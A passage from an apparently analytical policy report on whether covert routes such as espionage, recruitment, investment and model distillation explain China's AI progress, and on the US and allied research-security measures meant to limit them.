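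Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, faced charges of wire fraud and false statements over a post at Beijing University of Technology. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from funding bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies. NASA clarified in 2015 that this includes Chinese universities, but neither Hu's contracts nor his university's guidance included this clarification, according to Arnold & Porter's *Engineering Professor Acquitted in Latest Setback to DOJ’s “China Initiative”* (2021). The jury could not reach a verdict, and in September 2021 Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu on all counts. He found that Hu had not tried to deceive NASA, which had received the research it paid for. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021) reports that the FBI had watched Hu for two years after he refused to spy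 for the US government.

Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, told the university he was in Germany when he was in China setting up a laboratory and recruiting staff for Fuzhou University, though he denied being Fuzhou's employee or taking its money. In April 2022 a jury convicted him of three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement. The trial judge threw out the fraud convictions, sentenced him to time served and remarked that "this is not an espionage case". In July 2024 a federal appeals court reversed the remaining conviction by two votes to one (South China Morning Post's *US professor Feng ‘Franklin’ Tao wins reversal of conviction*). The majority held that prosecutors had not shown that his statement, on a university form, could have influenced a federal funding decision. Tao was left without a job and with legal bills of about $1.9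 million.

Police arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021. Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement in a tax return. They dropped the case a year later, reportedly after the Energy Department, which had funded him, told them it had not required him to disclose the foreign ties at issue.

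None of the four was charged with passing on secrets. Lieber had directly denied to investigators that he held a well-paid post. The other three cases depended on forms, and all three failed, for different reasons. Hu had not been told clearly what the rule covered, Tao's false answer had not affected a grant, and Chen's funder had apparently not asked for the information.

Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, did face an accusation of transferring protected technology, though his case predates the initiative. FBI agents arrested him in 2015 for allegedly sending colleagues in China the design of a pocket heater, which he had promised to keep confidential. The device is used to make superconducting films. His lawyers showed that the drawings were of a different device that was already public, and prosecutors dropped the charges. Rowe suggests that prosecutors could have avoided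 the mistake by consulting his university first.

### How many cases, and of what kind

The Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so every count depends on which cases the counter included. Reporters at MIT Technology Review built the fullest database, which in December 2021 contained 77 cases with about 150 defendants. Roughly a quarter of the cases alleged a breach of the Economic Espionage Act, and 23 concerned research integrity, which mostly meant undisclosed ties. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. Many of the others were abroad or still awaiting trial, so the conviction rate among those who faced a court was higher.

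The results were weaker for academics. The Wire China reported that, by the same reporters' count, prosecutors had indicted about 20 of them in three years and formally accused only one of stealing secrets. The advocacy group APA Justice reproduced a broader count of 24 academics and government scientists, nine of whom had won acquittals or dismissals by late 2021. APA Justice's *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report* found that the department had removed dismissed and acquitted cases, including Hu's, from its online list, which made the initiative look more successful than it was.

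Rowe studied the court files of eleven professors, including Xi, and found none charged with economic espionage. By her count, eight were convicted of at least one offence, one was acquitted and two had their cases dismissed. Tao later won his case, which reduces the number convicted to seven. Prosecutors therefore won most of these cases, but for offences such as fraud, false statements and tax evasion.

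The Department of Justice (2020) had defended the programme with figures on theft, stating that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged a benefit to the Chinese state and that around 60% of all trade-secret cases had some link to China. MIT Technology Review reports that in a study for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans, just under half of the defendants in a sample of cases from 1996 to 2020 allegedly stole secrets to benefit China. The two sets of figures cover different periods and offences, so both can be right. Neither provides much evidence about professors with undisclosed posts, since almost none of those professors were charged with theft.

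The department ended the initiative on 23 February 2022 but said that it would keep pursuing threats from China and other countries.

### The inquiries at the National Institutes of Health

Far more scientists lost their jobs through NIH inquiries than through the courts. *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agency has received allegations about 721 scientists since 2017 and, by 12 June 2026, had contacted the institutions of 273 of them.

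| Result | Scientists | Share of the 273 |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed foreign affiliation | 238 | 87% |
| Undisclosed grant support | 197 | 72% |
| Undisclosed talent award | 140 | 51% |
| At least one serious violation | 236 | 86% |
| No violation | 10 | 4% |
| Dismissal or resignation | 122 | 45% |
| Removal from NIH grants, including by dismissal or resignation | 179 | 66% |
| Criminal conviction | 3 | 1% |

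China was the country of concern in 243 of the 273 cases. The government recovered or reached agreement on almost $40 million in 55 cases, mostly without going to court.

Undisclosed Chinese support was common among the scientists whom NIH chose to pursue, but these figures do not establish how common it was among scientists with Chinese collaborators in general. The agency contacted institutions about only 38% of those named in allegations, presumably those with the strongest evidence against them. The figures also have no category for stolen secrets. The three convictions, of Lieber, Xiao-Jiang Li of Emory University and Song Guo Zheng of Ohio State University, were for false statements or tax offences.

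About three-quarters of the 273 scientists had described themselves as Asian. *Research Security* (2026), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, tested whether this reflected discrimination. If NIH had pursued Asian scientists on weaker evidence than others, its reviews of them should have found serious violations less often. GAO found no significant difference between racial groups. This is some evidence that NIH treated cases alike once it had received them, but weaker evidence about who attracted suspicion in the first place, because scientists whom nobody reported may have broken the same rules.

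GAO also heard concerns about fairness to individuals. A scientist usually depends on the university to contest an accusation, and the university may care more about keeping good relations with its funding agency. One person GAO consulted said the accused often do not receive enough information to defend themselves.

### Is non-disclosure a warning sign?

NIH considers undisclosed support a problem even when nothing is stolen. Lauer (2021), in *Foreign Interference in National Institutes of Health Funding and Grant Making Processes*, explains that it led the agency to make ill-informed decisions, sometimes paying for work that duplicated another project. Other applicants lost money they might have won. Stoff adds that universities hiding foreign funding gain an unfair advantage over those that report it.

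Security officials treat hidden ties as an early sign of technology transfer. John Brown, then the FBI's head of counterintelligence, told the Senate in 2019 that talent programmes often give participants an incentive to transfer their American research and other proprietary information to China. DTEX, which sells software for detecting insider threats, argues that gaps in disclosure can appear years before anyone copies a file. This is plausible, because a paid relationship has to start before the client can ask for anything improper. Disclosure also lets an employer check the terms of a second contract.

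The civil-rights groups Asian Americans Advancing Justice and the Brennan Center for Justice accused the government of racial profiling in its investigations of undisclosed foreign ties. Ninety members of Congress made a similar complaint to the attorney general in 2021, and 177 Stanford professors asked him to end the China Initiative. Scientists also argued that disclosure rules had been unclear and that universities had encouraged the collaborations that investigators later found suspicious. Emily Weinstein, then an analyst at CSET, wrote that classifying cases such as Charles Lieber's as espionage "does more harm than good".

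Stoff considers the threat from China enormous, but he agrees with the critics in objecting to official warnings about China stealing secrets from universities. He told the Senate that these warnings are "misleading and misguided", because most of what worries him is not theft under American law. He prefers civil penalties to criminal trials, if the penalties are large enough to matter. Stanford paid $1.9 million to settle allegations that it had failed to disclose foreign support, in a case involving grants that by his count totalled more than $14 million.

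The evidence from the courts and NIH suggests that non-disclosure often indicates a conflict of interest but is a poor sign of theft. A missing entry on a form is a reason to ask to see the contract, but not to assume that secrets have gone to China, especially when the research was going to be published anyway.

Failure to disclose a foreign post should become a more reliable sign of deliberate concealment as the rules become clearer. Before 2018, an omission could easily mean that a scientist had misunderstood a form that nobody checked. Most large funding agencies now use common disclosure forms, and university officials told GAO that the requirements have become less burdensome and more transparent, so a scientist who omits a paid Chinese post today has less of an excuse. But heavy penalties may discourage people from correcting old omissions. In the NIH cases that began with self-disclosure,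 54% of the scientists resigned or lost their jobs, compared with 35% in the cases that the agency's own staff found. The difference may arise because institutions report mainly the worst cases, after they have already acted, but a worried researcher could still conclude that staying quiet is safer.

### Song-Chun Zhu's move to Beijing

Song-Chun Zhu earned his doctorate at Harvard and joined the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2002. He became a leading expert in computer vision, the field of AI that deals with images. McKenzie (2024), in *Republicans Launch Research Security Probe into Former UCLA Scientist*, reports that Zhu joined a Chinese talent programme in 2010 and moved to China in 2020. His projects had received more than $30 million in federal grants. Peking University announced that he would lead its Institute for Artificial Intelligence and help set up another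 AI institute in Beijing.

Zhu's move was open and, as far as anyone has shown, lawful, but the years before it are more contentious. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) cites a Newsweek investigation which found that Zhu had set up a parallel institute near Wuhan and taken a post at a Beijing university that does military research, while the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF) were funding him. Stoff suspects that Zhu failed to disclose some of his foreign support and moved federally funded work into his own companies. Stoff says he gave the Defense Department extensive information in 2019 and saw no action before he left government in 2021. No charges against Zhu are publicly known, and no court has established what he disclosed.

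People who treat undisclosed ties as a warning can point to ten years in which a funder might have asked about Zhu's. In 2021, after he had left, the Office of Naval Research even awarded two grants worth $1.2 million for a project he had led. NSF told Newsweek that it learned of the risks only near the end of his funding, and the Defense Department replied that the grants involved many researchers. Asking Zhu for his Chinese contracts would have been reasonable whatever his origins, because a second institute could compete with the American work for his time and results. Under current law, a contract with any of the nine malign terms would have made him ineligible for federal funding.

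An early funding ban would have saved public money, but it would not have kept Zhu's expertise in the United States and might only have made him leave sooner. He had built up that expertise over his whole career and published much of it, and he was free to take it to another university. An honest mistake, the defence critics raise, may explain a forgotten visiting title, but he is unlikely to have overlooked a laboratory near Wuhan.

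Zhu's case is a weak example of losing frontier AI capability. He argues that China should not simply follow the American focus on language models that need vast amounts of data and computing power. CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* summarises a 2025 interview in which he recommends modelling human thought and learning from small amounts of data instead. China gained an experienced research leader who can train others, but today's strongest models are not based on his main line of work.

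## How much these routes explain of China's progress in AI

The case for tighter controls depends on the assumption that rivals acquire AI capability covertly often enough to matter. Documented cases show that such transfers happen, but not how much they contributed to China's progress. Measuring that would require estimating how much later China would have reached a given capability without the covert transfer.

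The estimate has to compare China's actual progress with what would have happened without the covert transfers. Chinese developers would still have read American papers, openly hired people from American companies, and looked for substitutes for what they could no longer copy, for example by paying experts to write training data. So a covert transfer might supply much of a model's training data but let developers finish the model only a few weeks sooner, while one sentence about a failed experiment might save them months.

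### East Germany's industrial spies

Nobody has published an estimate of how much these routes contributed to China's progress in AI. The best estimate from another field concerns East Germany, whose Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, received scientific and technical information from nearly 3,000 informants in the West. Its database of what they delivered survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck, and *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses it to measure what the spying was worth. The database lists 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989, with their dates, sources and keywords. It includes thefts that nobody in the West noticed, so it avoids the selection bias in court records.

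Most of the informants were engineers or other salaried employees. Half delivered four items or fewer, while one at the East German embassy in Washington delivered 5,344. East German companies could request specific items. In November 1986, Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of a 1-megabit memory chip, and in 1988 informants delivered manufacturing technology and a chip.

Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to sort the items into 16 industries. For each industry in East and West Germany, they calculated total factor productivity, a measure of how much output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The productivity gap narrowed more over three years in industries that had recently received more stolen information, after allowing for the initial gap and each country's own patenting. When the inflow of information rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount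 of variation, the gap shrank by 6.9 percentage points. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022) gives 7.3 points for the later, published version of the study.

The Stasi might have concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway, which would make the spying look more useful than it was. To check this, the two economists looked at what happened after productive informants stopped delivering, probably mostly for unrelated reasons such as retirement. The estimated effect was more than twice as large, but too imprecise to prove a real difference. The stolen information also had no clear effect on how 18 other developed countries performed against West Germany, which is what one would expect if the spying itself had helped East Germany.

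*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates that East German productivity at the end of the Cold War would have been 13.3% lower without espionage. The 2017 version of the paper put the figure at about 6%. At the pace East Germany was catching up in the 1980s, the lower figure is equivalent to about four years of catching up and the higher one to nine or ten. This conversion is rough, partly because espionage contributed to that pace. Even with the espionage, West German productivity was almost three times as high as East German productivity in 1989.

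Electronics is the closest parallel to AI, because the technology changed fast and the Stasi made it a priority. About two-thirds of the items the economists could sort concerned computers and electronics. East Germany still fell further behind in this industry, as West German productivity rose from 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. Without the spying, the ratio would have reached 6.6, according to the 2017 version.

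Most of the benefit came from the 2.8% of assessed items that Stasi evaluators rated "very valuable". Stolen information also helped most in industries where East Germany was already fairly close to West Germany, probably because its engineers could understand and apply it. Chinese AI developers are close to the frontier, so they should be able to make good use of what they obtain. But the more an East German industry received from spies, the less it patented itself.

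The figures cannot be applied directly to China. A Western embargo kept East Germany from buying much of the technology it wanted, and it had little access to foreign investment or returning emigrants, so spying probably added more there than it would in a country with many lawful ways to learn. The study also measured the productivity of whole industries over two decades, which provides little evidence of whether a stolen training method lets a developer finish an AI model a week or a year sooner.

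### The view that copying is central

Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, argues that Chinese developers would have fallen irrecoverably behind without "a coordinated campaign to steal and subvert American AI technology" (*China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, 2026). In testimony to a House committee (*China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, 2026), Mahmood claims that Chinese AI is "largely founded on the distillation of frontier American AI models", but concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

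The US government's claims grew stronger during 2026. In a White House memorandum in April, Michael Kratsios described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems" (quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). He was more cautious about the results, writing that the distilled models appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In September the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in a joint advisory, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese AI companies' strategy. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party jointly reported that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models".

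China's foreign ministry called the April accusations groundless, according to *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributed the accusations to American unease about China's advances, especially in open-source models.

Nearly all of this argument concerns distillation. Mahmood does not list investment among China's methods and cites only one exposed case of economic espionage against the American AI industry, that of Linwei Ding, who supposedly worked with Chinese intelligence officers. No such contact is publicly known, and a judge has since overturned Ding's espionage convictions. Mahmood also cites an estimate that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China. That figure roughly indicates how many people Beijing could approach, but it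 is not evidence that any have passed on secrets.

The evidence of distillation is much better. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* reports that Anthropic has attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese companies. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate that the first 16 million contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used to fine-tune R1. The comparison is misleading for DeepSeek, because Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to it, or 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens at the same average length. MiniMax obtained far more, through more than 13 million exchanges.

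CNAS argues that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would not go to this trouble unless distillation helped them. That is a good reason to believe it is useful. The three agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. This does not follow, because a company might make the same effort to save a few months or some money.

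The agencies' account of DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and its base model, V3. But DeepSeek had released R1 and V3 by January 2025, and the two American models came out that August and September. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but that would not explain the original models, which made DeepSeek famous. DeepSeek may still have copied from earlier American models. V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT, which suggests that it was trained on ChatGPT's answers, although these were common on the public web by then.

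Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a stronger case. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration had made a similar accusation in July. According to SCSP, K3 scored 158 and Fable 5 scored 163 on an index that combines many tests. Nobody outside Moonshot knows what K3 would have scored without data from Fable 5.

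Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, doubts that distillation is the main reason China keeps up. Her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) explains that distillation can speed up or replace parts of training, mostly by supplying data, but cannot reproduce a whole model. She considers several other factors at least as important and calls Chinese AI scientists "genuinely innovative". Just Security, which published an argument for sanctions, also acknowledged in spring 2026 that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one laboratory. The agencies' September summary claims "significantly shorter AI development timelines" but gives no figure.

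### What a steady gap can show

One argument that Chinese labs copy American models relies on the timing of their releases. Mahmood points out that since early 2025 the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones. Independent research should produce an irregular pattern, with breakthroughs on both sides. A lab that copies has to wait for a new American model, collect its answers and train on them, so its own model always comes out a few months later.

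The gap has been less steady than this suggests. SCSP estimates from an Epoch AI chart that it was about 26 index points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before or just as the documented distillation campaigns began in late 2024, and the gap widened while they continued. This timing does not favour distillation as the main cause, and SCSP itself warns that "convergence does not establish causation". However, earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and American companies may have sped up in 2025 for unrelated reasons.

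Even a perfectly steady gap could have another cause. Suppose that both countries' effective computing power, meaning chips and better training methods combined, grows at the same rate and that one country always has several times as much. The other will then reach each level after a constant delay:

delay in years = log(leader's advantage) ÷ log(growth per year)

If the leader has a fivefold advantage in computing power and growth is tenfold a year, a follower that copies nothing would trail by a little over eight months. These numbers are only illustrative, but an earlier article in Just Security also attributes China's average lag of seven months since 2023 partly to America's advantage in computing power. Followers can also learn openly from a new release, as they did from OpenAI's o1.

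CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American models in coding and science than on abstract puzzles. This may be because technical skills are easier to distil, or because Chinese companies spend their limited resources on skills that customers will pay for.

Models that American companies withhold are a better test of whether China depends on copying, because outsiders cannot easily collect their answers. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding in September 2026 that the newest model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from general release five months earlier. Z.ai could hardly have distilled it on a large scale, yet its own model caught up on this task after about the usual delay. Copying may still have helped, since the three agencies say that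 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But the case weakens the idea that China can match only the models it can query.

### Researchers and methods from China

In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, most of them for just a year. The study relied on publication records, so it could have missed jobs at companies that publish little. Even so, it is good evidence that DeepSeek did not depend on people recruited from American laboratories. It does not address distillation, which a team that has never left China can carry out.

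Other data also suggest that few leading researchers have returned. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, followed 100 top Chinese AI researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Yet the share of the world's top AI researchers who work in China rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, according to MacroPolo, another think tank. Most of that growth probably came from people who had stayed in China. A few returnees can still matter a great deal, as a few stolen documents did in East Germany, but the best-known recruits, such as Yao Shunyu at Tencent, moved openly.

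Chinese developers have also produced methods that others use. In February 2024 DeepSeek published GRPO, a way to train models on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts the same problem several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. GRPO saves memory and computing power because it doesn't need the second large model that the standard method used to predict the score. The French developer Mistral used a version of GRPO for its first reasoning model in 2025. American companies also build on finished Chinese models. O'Brien reports that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, based a product on a model from Moonshot.

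These examples disprove the claim that China can only copy, but they do not show that its progress is entirely home-grown. A company can invent a training method and still apply it to data taken from a competitor.

Lohn told the US-China commission that China obtains expertise by attracting or coercing researchers, hardware by smuggling chips, and model capabilities by distillation. He did not say how much each route has contributed to China's progress. He considers Chinese systems "impressively capable", regardless of how much theft has contributed. He adds that China would have to steal a closed system such as Mythos to learn what it can do. The company that owns such a model may also hold a list of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which would be valuable to any intelligence service.

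Of the three routes Lohn describes, only expertise depends on recruiting people, and much of that recruiting is done openly. On the public evidence, covert hiring and investment have probably done very little to advance China's leading models. Distillation may have saved some developers months, and smuggled chips may have helped as much or more.

### FBI investigations and AI prosecutions

People who think the known cases are only a small part of the theft often cite the FBI's caseload. In February 2020 its director, Christopher Wray, said the bureau had about 1,000 investigations into suspected Chinese theft of American technology. By January 2022 he put the number at more than 2,000, with a new one opening about every 12 hours. He gave no separate figure for AI.

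There have been very few AI-related convictions, and none for economic espionage now stands. Toner called Ding the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. That is true only if self-driving cars don't count as AI, because Xiaolang Zhang, a former Apple engineer, pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing secrets from Apple's car project before leaving for the Chinese carmaker XPeng.

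There are at least two possible explanations for why thousands of investigations have led to only a few convictions. Most thieves may escape prosecution because they are in China or because a trial would reveal intelligence sources. Or most suspicions may be wrong or too weak to prosecute. The FBI's total also includes hacking and covers every technology, not only AI. Even a complete count of thefts would not measure China's progress, because it would give a useless drawing the same weight as the training recipe for a leading model. The Stasi's files suggest that a small share of stolen material provides most of the benefit.

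### Evidence that would settle the question

The most direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. CNAS explains that nobody outside the Chinese developer can do this because the developer has the model and its other training data, while records of the copied answers are scattered among American companies. Each full-size run could also cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller experiments are feasible, and Epoch AI has found that distillation meaningfully improved publicly available models on particular tests. But an effect measured on a small model may not hold for a large one.

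American companies could learn more about how much distillation helps Chinese developers by closing one developer's accounts months before another's and comparing how fast the two improve afterwards. Glitz and Meyersson made a similar comparison using informants who stopped delivering information. The comparison would understate the effect of distillation if the blocked developer switched to copying from another Chinese model.

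Measuring how much recruitment contributed would require records from inside the new employer. Investigators would need to know when a person arrived, which unpublished methods the team began using afterwards, and whether the team was already working on those methods. For investment, they would need to know what information the investor saw and who received it. Such records occasionally emerge in court cases, and a defector might bring some. A complete archive like the Stasi's usually becomes public only after a government falls.

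Congress may improve the evidence on distillation. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026 would require a government assessment that names the companies responsible for distillation and describes their methods. Just Security expects the resulting reports to show what part distillation plays in each company's development. The assessment would not cover recruitment or investment.

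## Research-security measures and what each can stop

Tighter controls are worth having only if they reduce the flow of technology. Most of the controls governments have added in recent years apply to universities. They are part of research security, the rules and practices intended to keep foreign governments from misappropriating or steering research. AI companies' own measures are newer and mostly voluntary.

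### Fundamental research and the directive of 1985

In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration feared that Soviet scientists were gaining militarily useful knowledge from American universities. A National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, reported in 1982 that much American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but very little of it through open scientific communication. The panel recommended strict controls in a few narrow areas and openness everywhere else.

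President Reagan largely followed this advice in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) of September 1985. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly. Proprietary research and industrial development fall outside the definition. Under the directive, the government must classify a federally funded project if national security requires controlling it. Otherwise, the government may not restrict the research unless a statute allows it.

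This definition of fundamental research covers a university paper on a new training method but not the unpublished recipe for a commercial model. Later administrations kept the directive. The newer rules mostly work around it by regulating who may take part in or pay for research, while leaving scientists free to publish the results.

### Disclosure and talent programmes

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) in January 2021. It requires researchers who apply for federal funding to list their positions, other funding and talent-programme contracts, including foreign ones. The funding agency can compare the list with other evidence, such as the affiliations on a researcher's papers, and ask the university for the contracts if something is missing. Consequences range from having to correct the form to losing funding or being referred for prosecution.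 Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must run a security programme that covers computer security, foreign travel and staff training.

The 2022 law on malign talent programmes goes further, because a researcher who has a contract with such a programme cannot receive the money even after disclosing the contract.

Disclosure works best on researchers who are willing to tell the truth, because a funder can then object to a second laboratory before the work starts. A researcher who lies may escape notice if the foreign post leaves no public trace, but a clear question makes the lie easier to punish, as in the prosecution of Charles Lieber. Neither disclosure nor the threat of punishment prevents a scientist from giving up American grants and moving abroad.

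### Deemed exports and visas

American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A company that shows a controlled manufacturing process to an Indian engineer in Texas has, in law, exported it to India. The employer must therefore check whether the technology is on a control list and whether exporting it to India requires a licence, and must obtain any required licence before giving the engineer access. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States, published information or fundamental research.

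These "deemed exports" matter a good deal in chipmaking but much less in AI. The Commerce Department's October 2022 controls on advanced AI chips exempted deemed exports. The department also abandoned its plan to control model weights, and training methods are generally not on the export-control lists. An AI laboratory can therefore usually share its most valuable secrets with a Chinese researcher without seeking government permission.

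Visa rules apply before a person reaches the laboratory. A presidential proclamation of May 2020 bars Chinese graduate students and visiting researchers who have ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under it by that September. Researchers at Georgetown's CSET estimated in 2021 that the rule could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, or 16 to 27% of the Chinese citizens who would otherwise begin American graduate degrees in science and engineering. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to revoke Chinese students' visas "aggressively", but within months President Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

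A visa officer can act on an applicant's known link to a military university. But an intelligence service can choose someone without such a link, or approach someone who already works at the target company, as Yanjun Xu did with the engineer at GE Aviation.

### Limits on joint research

The most disputed proposal is the SAFE Research Act, which the House of Representatives attached to its defence bill in 2025. Agarwal's *House Passes FY26 NDAA*, published by the Association of American Universities, says the act would have stopped every federal agency from funding researchers who collaborate with a "hostile foreign entity". Researchers would have remained ineligible for five years after ending such a collaboration, unless they ended it within 90 days of the law's passage (Zhang, 2025). Even work with graduate students from certain countries could have counted as collaboration, according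 to the University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA conference bill is released* (2025).

Universities objected that the broad definitions would force them to end contact with many foreign institutions. More than 750 scholars signed a letter against the act, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025). Congress left the measure out of the final defence act in December 2025, but kept a narrower rule that limits Pentagon funding for researchers supported by institutions on the "1286 list", the Pentagon's list of foreign institutions whose activities it considers a threat.

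John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, introduced a successor in May 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), or SIRA Act, would restrict the use of the grant instead of disqualifying the researcher. It would bar anyone from spending federal research money on a collaboration with an entity on any of 14 named government lists, or with a person associated with such an entity. Collaboration would include writing a paper together, sharing data and jointly supervising a student. An agency head could waive the ban case by case. AIP's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act of 2026* lists six Republican co-sponsors and no Democrats. In October, Moolenaar was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

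Agencies have meanwhile adopted much of this on their own. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) describes it as a move from weighing risks case by case to a full ban. Senior researchers on an NSF grant may not hold a post at a listed institution, take its money or work with its employees on the funded project. The ban covers nearly all Chinese research institutions, according to a news report quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*.

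NSF said it would apply the ban in the fiscal year that began on 1 October. Researchers and universities will have to certify that they comply, and a false certification could expose them to damages under the False Claims Act, according to Steptoe's *New NSF policy on collaborations with restricted entities raises significant compliance risks*. NSF's announcement did not define collaboration, and the University of Kentucky warned its staff that co-authorship might count.

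The Pentagon has gone furthest in enforcement. It ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding (Peck, 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*). It announced the results in October, and *Moolenaar* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) describes them as the end of more than 80 collaborations with Chinese entities. Newsroom America instead refers to "termination-related actions", so the number of separate projects may be smaller.

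The broadest restriction, a set of rules for all federal grants that the White House budget office proposed in May 2026, is on hold. The proposal cited as a model the NASA funding ban at issue in Anming Hu's case. A stopgap spending law signed on 2 September blocks it until 11 December, according to Nonprofit Brief's *OMB Grant Rule Freeze Signed Into Law* (2026). None of the pending funding bills would extend the block, according to the campaign page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*. Ngun (2026), in *Protecting Research in the Final Stretch of 2026*, writes that several agencies have already put parts of the proposal, including new limits on foreign collaboration, into their own policies.

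Bans on joint research can close a channel for tacit knowledge, because partners in a shared project exchange unpublished data and visit each other's laboratories. But the bans depend on lists that agencies compiled for other reasons. UCSF points out that the lists in NSF's policy come from different laws with different purposes, and one list in the SIRA Act concerns forced labour. Published results also remain available to everyone, including the listed institutions.

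### Canada, the Netherlands and Britain

Canada combines a list of institutions with a list of subjects. Since May 2024, researchers who apply for federal grants in a sensitive field, such as AI, must attest that nobody with a named role on the project is affiliated with, or supported by, a listed institution. The institution list initially had 103 names, most of them in China and the rest in Russia and Iran. A Canadian botanist can therefore keep a partner at a listed university, as long as the project doesn't advance a sensitive technology. NSF's announced ban, by contrast, applies to all subjects.

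Under a bill that the Dutch government published for consultation in April 2025, officials would screen researchers and master's students before they gain access to designated sensitive knowledge at universities and research institutes. The government expected about 8,000 checks a year. It had reason to be careful about singling out nationalities, because in 2010 a Dutch court struck down a rule that barred Iranians from certain nuclear-related courses.

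Britain already requires many foreign postgraduates and researchers in sensitive subjects to get a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can get a visa. The Guardian reported that the office turned down 1,104 applicants in 2022, up from 13 in 2016. The rise shows that the office became stricter or received riskier applications, but it doesn't measure how many of those applicants would have taken anything.

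Canada's approach is cheaper to run and easier to predict, because applicants can check whether an institution is listed. Individual screening can find risks that a list of institutions would miss, but officials have to judge people mostly by their past. Both approaches focus on research institutions. In July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced a Russian engineer to three years in prison for passing chip technology to Russia. He had worked for the Dutch companies ASML and NXP, where university screening would not have applied.

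### Inside AI companies

The most detailed plan for protecting a frontier laboratory is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published in 2024. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building, and defined five levels of security. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal gangs and most insiders, and level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues judged that level 5 was not yet achievable and would take years of work and government help.

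Their most urgent advice was that a company should keep its weights on a few closely watched systems, cut the number of people with access, and run a programme to detect insider threats.

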